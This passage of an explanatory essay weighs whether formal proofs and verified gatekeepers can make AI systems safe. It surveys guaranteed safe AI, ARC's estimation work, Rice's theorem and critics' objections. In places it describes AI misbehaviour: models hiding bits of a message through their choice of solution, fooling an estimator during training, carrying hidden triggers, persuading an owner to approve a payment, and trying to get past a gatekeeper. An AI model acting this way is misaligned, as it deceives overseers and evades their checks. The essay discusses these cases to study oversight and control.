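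This explanation allows shortcuts. Because attention takes a weighted average, the team could prove that a network is right on a mixed input if it is right on certain simpler ones, with at most three different numbers. Further shortcuts treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, or replace a table of weights with a simple trend. These are three of the 102 proof strategies they tried:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
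|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Every row covers the same networks and differs only in how much Gross and colleagues could prove about them. With some of the strategies that used little compute, they could prove only that accuracy was at least 0.0003%.

The bounds get worse because the explanation doesn't fit perfectly. The small parts it leaves out look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the largest error they could cause. When the team simplified each of four matrices before multiplying them, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The team suspects there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better understanding alone won't make proofs about deep networks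 both short and strong.

The proofs may still be useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful account of a network should yield a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so researchers can compare accounts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a ReLU layer in a network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock. But both tasks have an exact specification. Interpretability research can explain what a network does, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it does not directly address how to specify the behaviour people want.

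### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest considering the typical case instead of the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, pursues this idea through *heuristic arguments*. Suppose 100 small errors each push a result up or down by 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, in case they all push the same way. If nobody knows of any connection between them, a sensible estimate of the total is about 10, the square root of 100, because independent errors largely cancel. If somebody later discovers that half of them always push in the same direction, the estimate rises to about 50. A valid proof never needs such revision, but its answer of 100 is too pessimistic in both cases.

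In 2025 the centre adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs, as *Competing with sampling* explains. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the underlying conjecture that a method that uses the network's structure can always estimate at least as well as sampling. This would matter most for rare failures. If one input in a million causes a disaster, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it.

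Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached this goal for networks with random weights. They estimated the average output for normally distributed inputs by computing a summary of the possible values at each layer from the summary at the layer before. The summary includes the averages, how the values vary together and, for more accuracy, how far their distribution departs from a normal one. For a single unit, this is a textbook calculation that doesn't require running the unit on any inputs. If the total input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

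On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions and for a fixed number of layers, the saving in computing time grows in proportion to the network's width.

However, these networks were untrained. Training creates connections among the weights, and heuristic estimates go wrong when they leave out a connection. Work on random networks is also unfinished, since the Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve on its own methods for them.

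*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the centre's eventual plan, which is to estimate how often an AI system will cause a catastrophe and to train the system until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate even though training would push the system towards fooling it. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". The plan also requires somebody to define a mathematical function that scores the system's outputs or their effects, although the function can be too slow to compute in practice.

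### Honest and harmless

To define such a function for an honest assistant, we might require that it believe whatever it asserts. To check that, we would have to say which of the numbers inside the network amount to a belief. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as an open question how much confidence to place in an explanation when several fit the same behaviour. If there were two rival accounts of what a network believes, the same reply could be honest under one account and a lie under the other. The definition would also allow an assistant to mislead people with a genuine photograph from the wrong war, as long as it said nothing false about it.

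Whether an answer is "harmless" depends even more on things outside the network. A nurse and a poisoner may use the same words to ask what dose of a medicine is fatal. Statistical certificates avoid defining harmlessness by asking people to label examples, which makes those labels the standard for what counts as harmless. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies language models using imperfect judges, warns that any bias in the labels carries over to the certificate, and that statistical validity should not be confused with "objective moral correctness".

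One can accept all this and still think that proof has a role, because a specification doesn't have to capture harmlessness exactly. It only has to be strict enough. Let P be a rule that can be written down, such as "the assistant never sends money without its owner's approval". P is a *conservative proxy* if:

> for every action *x*, if *x* satisfies P, then *x* does not cause the harm in question.

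Nobody can prove this statement without a definition of the harm. But people can judge whether it is true, and that may be much easier than defining harm in general. For payments, a bank could list every way money leaves an account and check that P covers each one. The list of approved DNA sequences works the same way.

A conservative proxy also needs a safe fallback, such as braking for a car or rejecting an order for a DNA synthesizer. The closest equivalent for an assistant is to answer "I can't help with that", which satisfies almost any rule about forbidden content. But if the user asks how to help a choking child, the child could die because of that answer. So a rule based only on the text cannot be conservative about every kind of harm, even if it allows nothing but refusals.

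Proxies therefore seem adequate when the harm requires an action that people can list, but not when it comes from what the words mean to the reader. Many real cases involve both kinds of harm. The rule about payments would stop an assistant from emptying its owner's account on its own, but the assistant could still persuade the owner to approve the transfer.

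## Can proof guarantee that an advanced AI is safe in the world?

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should run only with a proof that they obey certain rules, and only on hardware that would not run anything else. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesizers would also require proofs. They reasoned that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. That is true if the model of the system is correct, but an intelligent machine may be better than people at finding errors in the model.

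Dalrymple and colleagues developed this idea into a family of approaches called *guaranteed safe AI*. They begin with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a network so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a cipher. A clean test record can also mislead. The paper suggests that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass that test 37% of the time.

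The paper uses bridges as its model of progress. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the paper credits a deeper theory of engineering with reducing the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### The three components

The plan has three components besides the AI system itself. The *world model* is a system model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* establishes that the AI system, or a particular output from it, meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

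| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
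| 4 | Models proven consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with networks that recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
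| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough to read |

The paper calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 9 includes ordinary formal proofs, which nobody has to read because a small program can check them. The top level for world models suits claims that are true whatever the world is like, such as "this function sorts any list", but not claims about the world, such as "nobody gets hurt". One system can also mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

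Many specifications would need a definition of harm, and the paper offers one as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. The definition is precise, but somebody still has to choose the default, and that choice can determine whether an event counts as harmful. Suppose the operators of a dam flood a meadow to protect a town, when releasing water earlier would have spared both. They caused harm if the default is a dry meadow, but not if it is the flood that would have covered the whole valley without a dam.

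The world model also has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes engineers know the probabilities, for example from years of records about a valve. Sometimes nobody can give any, which is called *Knightian uncertainty*. The formal definition covers both:

> *m*(state, action) = a set of probability distributions over what happens next

The set contains one probability distribution if the probabilities are known and many under Knightian uncertainty, and a guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

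### A reservoir and its gatekeeper

Suppose an AI system decides when to release water from a reservoir, which now stands at 47 metres. The specification requires the chance of the level exceeding 50 metres to be at most 1 in 100,000. The AI system can operate the dam only by sending plans to a *gatekeeper*, Ammann's name for the part between the AI and the world. The gatekeeper passes on only the plans that the verifier approves.

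In the world model, rain and rivers raise the water level by 0 to 0.5 metres an hour while the gate is shut. The model assigns no probabilities to the rates in this range, so the verifier assumes the worst case. The gate fails to open on 1 attempt in 100, and operators can try once an hour. Once open, it releases water at least as fast as water can arrive.

The AI system proposes to keep the gate shut for four hours, to save water for generating electricity in the evening. By then the level is at most 49 metres. It can exceed 50 metres only if the gate then fails three times in a row. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1 in a million, so the gatekeeper approves the plan. If the AI system proposes five hours instead, two failures are enough. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

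Now suppose an engineer points out that ice could jam the gate for days. The records support a failure rate of 1 in 100, but they don't show that failures are independent. If the world model includes the case where one failure means all later attempts fail, the risk is 1 in 100 for every plan, and none passes. This result is useful because it shows that the dam needs a more reliable gate before anyone considers the AI.

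In an arrangement Ammann describes, the gatekeeper checks only that a simple backup could still take over after the next step, so it doesn't have to examine the whole day in advance. Here the backup opens the gate, and the water level must be at most 49 metres for it to have three attempts at this. The AI system may therefore keep the gate shut for another hour whenever the level is at most 48.5 metres. If there is little rain, it can wait much longer than four hours. A runtime monitor can also call the backup if the water rises faster than the world model allows.

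None of this helps if the world model is wrong in a way the backup can't handle, for instance because a dam upstream has burst. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proven plan meets its specification over *n* steps with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour, this is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The proof's 1 in a million hardly matters by comparison. The proof can't supply the value of ε, which is a judgement about how well people understand rivers and gates.

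### Rice's theorem

Critics sometimes object that *Rice's theorem* rules out such a gatekeeper. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The theorem follows from the fact that no procedure can decide whether every program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is that it stops and stopping if the result is that it runs forever. The procedure would be wrong about that program.

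Now suppose a gatekeeper must decide whether programs ever delete a certain database. For any program M, one can write another:

> Run M without letting it touch anything. If M stops, delete the database.

This program is harmless exactly when M runs forever. A gatekeeper that could always tell whether a program performs a deletion could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

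A short, readable program can cause the same difficulty. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so no gatekeeper can certify this program yet.

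Pérez-Acle considers gatekeepers that must back each verdict with machine-checkable evidence, such as a proof in Lean. For a rule such as "never delete the database", running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no system of evidence can clear every harmless program. For other rules, no system of evidence can establish every violation either. One example is the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. If the program has published a word with one value of the secret and nothing with another, it may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slow.

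Every sound system of evidence also misses a harmless program about as long as its own checker:

> Search for a proof that this program is harmless. If you find one, delete the database.

If the checker accepted a proof that the program is harmless, the program would delete the database and the proof would be wrong. A sound checker therefore never accepts one, so the program searches forever and does no damage, but the checker can't certify that it is harmless.

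A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program. The question is also decidable for a machine with finite memory, but one with 64 bits can pass through 2⁶⁴ states, which would take 585 years to check at a billion per second.

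These results depend on what the gatekeeper has to achieve. Pérez-Acle assumes that programs can express any computation with no limit on running time, that the rule concerns visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs checkable evidence. A gatekeeper can check a rule about a program's text, such as "contains no instruction to delete", by reading the program. Pérez-Acle also discusses work by Melo and colleagues on restricted AI systems with fixed-length inputs, for which exact answers are possible. Exact answers are also possible for the ReLU networks in the verification competition.

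Above all, the theorems concern a gatekeeper that must judge every program correctly. A gatekeeper may instead reject whatever it can't verify. Let O be the programs it must admit and P all the permitted ones. It needs only a set A that it can check, with

> O ⊆ A ⊆ P

If people only need programs that load a number and return it, A can be the list of programs of that form. Linux already takes this approach with eBPF programs, which are small extensions that users load into the core of the operating system. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

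Omohundro makes the same point in reply to critics, arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary software because engineers can design systems so that a proof exists. The verified programs in use confirm that he is right. Rice's theorem is a reason to make the AI system supply the proof along with its program, since checking a proof is easy even if no general method can find one. The theorem leaves open how much useful work fits inside A.

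Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, and only 1.6% took the forbidden action. Watching the first eight steps caught all of the four-instruction programs that did so, but missed 30.2% of the 24-instruction ones that did. Watching 128 steps missed none. The hard cases are built on purpose, so this result is reassuring about careless programmers but not about an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper.

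### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson published several practical objections in 2024. The first is that proofs are about symbols, so they can at best establish something about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

Omohundro answered with the example of bridges. Engineers design them using models and tables of material properties, and some have stood for centuries. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a proof that it follows every rule in the engineers' handbook. Another participant in the discussion replied that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could probably obey every written rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful AI, and he wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class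 of adversaries.

In that case, the bridges are weak evidence for his proposal. Their record shows that approximate models are good enough when nobody is looking for gaps in them, a condition he expects AI to remove. Choosing the class of adversaries also adds an assumption that may be wrong.

The discussion turned to a real bridge, the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed after a container ship lost power and hit it. A critic asked what anyone could have proved about the ship. A circuit diagram assumes that the power supply never fails, while a model based on fundamental physics allows for failure but requires a calculation far too complex to carry out. Omohundro replied that one can't prevent physical failures in general, only limit their probability and the damage they do. That is sensible, but it is much weaker than "provably impossible". Like the guarantee in the reservoir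 example, it depends on a failure rate that somebody has to measure.

He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that it holds up to energies far above those of chemistry. Even if he is right, the equations alone don't provide a usable bound. One critic noted that nobody could work out how water freezes under pressure from the fundamental theory alone. Physicists find approximations for each problem, usually with the help of experiments, and a proof would have to bound the error of every approximation it relied on. That is a world model at level 4 in the table above.

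The second limitation Dickson describes is that the most serious dangers are too complex to model. Besides DNA, he considers a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. Someone who reads an answer could use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is hard even to say whose mind the world model should represent.

Ammann replies, as she does for DNA, that a guarantee needs only a bound. Her example of a useful simplification comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but modelling it as three springs worked well enough. She acknowledges that nobody has a certified bound on the error of this model. The robot can rely on an unproven approximation because losing a point does no harm.

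Human behaviour is harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them, as the reservoir model does for rain. If the set contains every possible response to a message, it includes the reader hurting someone, so the gatekeeper can never approve a message. Leaving such responses out makes the guarantee depend on an assumption about human nature. Ammann's reply therefore works well for water levels but not for Dickson's chatbot example.

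The third limitation is missing data. Even with perfect laws, a simulation needs data about its starting state. Scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up over a billion terabytes.

This objection is weaker, because the proof doesn't have to simulate the person. A bound can hold forever even when the starting point isn't known exactly, as with the Lorenz equations. Omohundro's example is a weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy limits how far it can ever swing. But nobody knows of a comparable law for people. When a critic made the same point about neural networks, Omohundro accepted that one can't predict an intelligent system in detail and proposed constraining its actions instead. That is often possible, but the world model still has to predict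 what those actions lead to.

Fourth, Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he expected it to give little help with models and specifications before superintelligence, which would be too late. Progress on proofs has favoured Omohundro's view. In 2024 he reported experts' predictions that AI systems would prove theorems at the level of someone with a PhD by 2026. Dickson now looks too pessimistic about specifications, at least for small programs, where AI systems can write good specifications and find mistakes in those written by people. He may still be right about models of bodies and societies. An AI system can write equations for a cell in seconds, but somebody has to do experiments to check whether they are true.

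Dickson's last limitation concerns the claim that anyone could check a proof while placing very little trust in its supplier. This is true of the proof itself, but a buyer also has to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no extra wires. Similarly, a person using a chatbot over the internet has no simple way to know which program is answering. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection.

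Omohundro would reduce the need for inspection by using the same tamper-detecting hardware he wants in DNA synthesizers. Most of the inspection would then happen at the factory, where it may be easier, but it would still be necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their certificates with the checks that made nuclear treaties possible. The comparison also supports Dickson, because those treaties relied on inspectors visiting the sites.

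### Has the problem only moved?

A more general worry is that the proposal only moves the hard part of AI safety into the world model. If it is hard to tell whether an AI system's plan will hurt anybody, it is just as hard to write a model that gives the right answer for every plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least states them explicitly, so others can challenge them. This is a real advantage, though it doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to be true. In the reservoir example, the engineer could object to the assumption about ice because somebody had written it down.

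The second is that a world model can be much simpler than the AI system it is used to check. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays well is far more complicated. Moving the problem is worthwhile if doing so makes it easier. It does for chess and for the reservoir, where the gatekeeper needs only a few numbers to check a plan, however the AI system arrived at it. It may not for a chatbot, because predicting how people will respond to a message could require a model as complicated as the AI.

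The difficulty also arises in software alone. Another participant, who strongly favours proofs about code, described a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on someone else's computer. By chance, the requests trigger a bug that nobody knows about. A proof that this can't happen would need a world model that includes the software on that computer and on every other computer the program might contact. It is easy to prove that the program contacts no other computers, or only approved ones, but neither proof shows that the approved computers have no such bug.

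Ammann's narrower version of the proposal avoids some of this. She presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to get useful work from AI systems too dangerous to interact with directly, because they might understand human psychology well enough to exploit it. People would give the system a precisely stated task and receive only a solution that had been checked.

A correct solution could still contain a hidden message. If a task has 1,024 acceptable designs, an AI system can convey 10 bits by choosing among them, and its choices over many tasks can encode a text. Ammann therefore wants a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI system can then choose only between giving it and declining to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

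This is a good design, and it needs no model of psychology. But few tasks have a single solution. Infinitely many programs sort a list correctly, so somebody would have to specify the exact program text or a rule for choosing among them, such as "the shortest, and the first in alphabetical order". Proving that no shorter program works could be much harder than writing one. A commenter on her reply asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only where they could prove both correctness and uniqueness. The value of the narrow version depends on that fraction, and nobody in the exchange estimated it.

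Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who also criticised the plan for DNA, attended the workshop where the paper began and turned down an offer to co-author it. In his rejoinder to Ammann, he complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the plan is feasible, but the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that it matters. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. He calls the plan "vaporware", meaning a product announced but never delivered.

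The complaint is fair. A proof about the reservoir is feasible because the reservoir has one measured level and one gate. An AI system that exploits human psychology is frightening because it has nothing so simple to measure or control, so the reservoir example gives little support to claims about such a system.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a weaker argument when he says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This works only against someone who claims an unconditional guarantee about the physical world. A guarantee always has assumptions, and a monitor checks whether they still hold. The proof about the reservoir, for example, assumes that the level rises by at most half a metre an hour, and it is consistent to prove a theorem from that assumption and also monitor the water level.

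### Feasibility and promises

Some advocates seemed to claim that proof could guarantee an advanced AI is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about ensuring that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons. In the later discussion, Omohundro said he mainly wanted proofs for more mundane things, such as software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak keys, and trustworthy records of how a part was made. One reader thanked him for the clarification, having thought the newer writing promised safe behaviour from the AI itself. The two sides hardly disagree about these narrower aims. Dickson also expects proofs about code to remain valuable, and Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of formal tools that extend current practice.

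Dickson reads the proposals as promising failure rates of zero. That is a reasonable reading of the 2023 paper but not of the 2024 one, whose definition allows a limit on the probability of failure, or even an estimate that would become accurate given enough computing. Such an estimate might be far off when somebody has to decide whether to switch the AI on, so calling it a guarantee invites misunderstandings like Dickson's.

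Yet the later paper does propose ambitious uses for the method, as its critics say. Its examples include household robots that ensure no harm comes to people, an AI system that diagnoses diseases using a model of the human body, and one that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. Its definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification.

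The remaining factual question is whether anyone can build a world model of people, bodies or societies whose bounds are both true and tight enough to permit useful actions. Neither Rice's theorem nor chaos nor missing data rules out such a model. But the advocates' best examples are physical systems with a few measured quantities, and they have not offered a model for a case where the danger comes from how people respond. Until someone does, the sceptics have the stronger argument on this question.

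### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice. In November 2025 it moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. That now looks like a good decision, because general-purpose AI systems produced the very large Lean proofs of 2026, leaving a public programme with less reason to pay for its own machine learning.

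The programme now plans to start with cybersecurity. The method has the best chance there because the world model mostly covers what processors do and what an attacker can send, and engineers already have usable descriptions of both. According to the programme's May 2026 thesis, trust increasingly rests on the specifications as machines take over the rest of the work. Hatfield-Dodds could accept much of that, since people still have to decide whether a specification is the right one.

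He also asked for a demonstration project. AI systems have since verified the core of the xv6 operating system and a cryptographic library that Signal uses, which is good evidence for the narrow aims Omohundro described. Neither project needed a world model that includes people.
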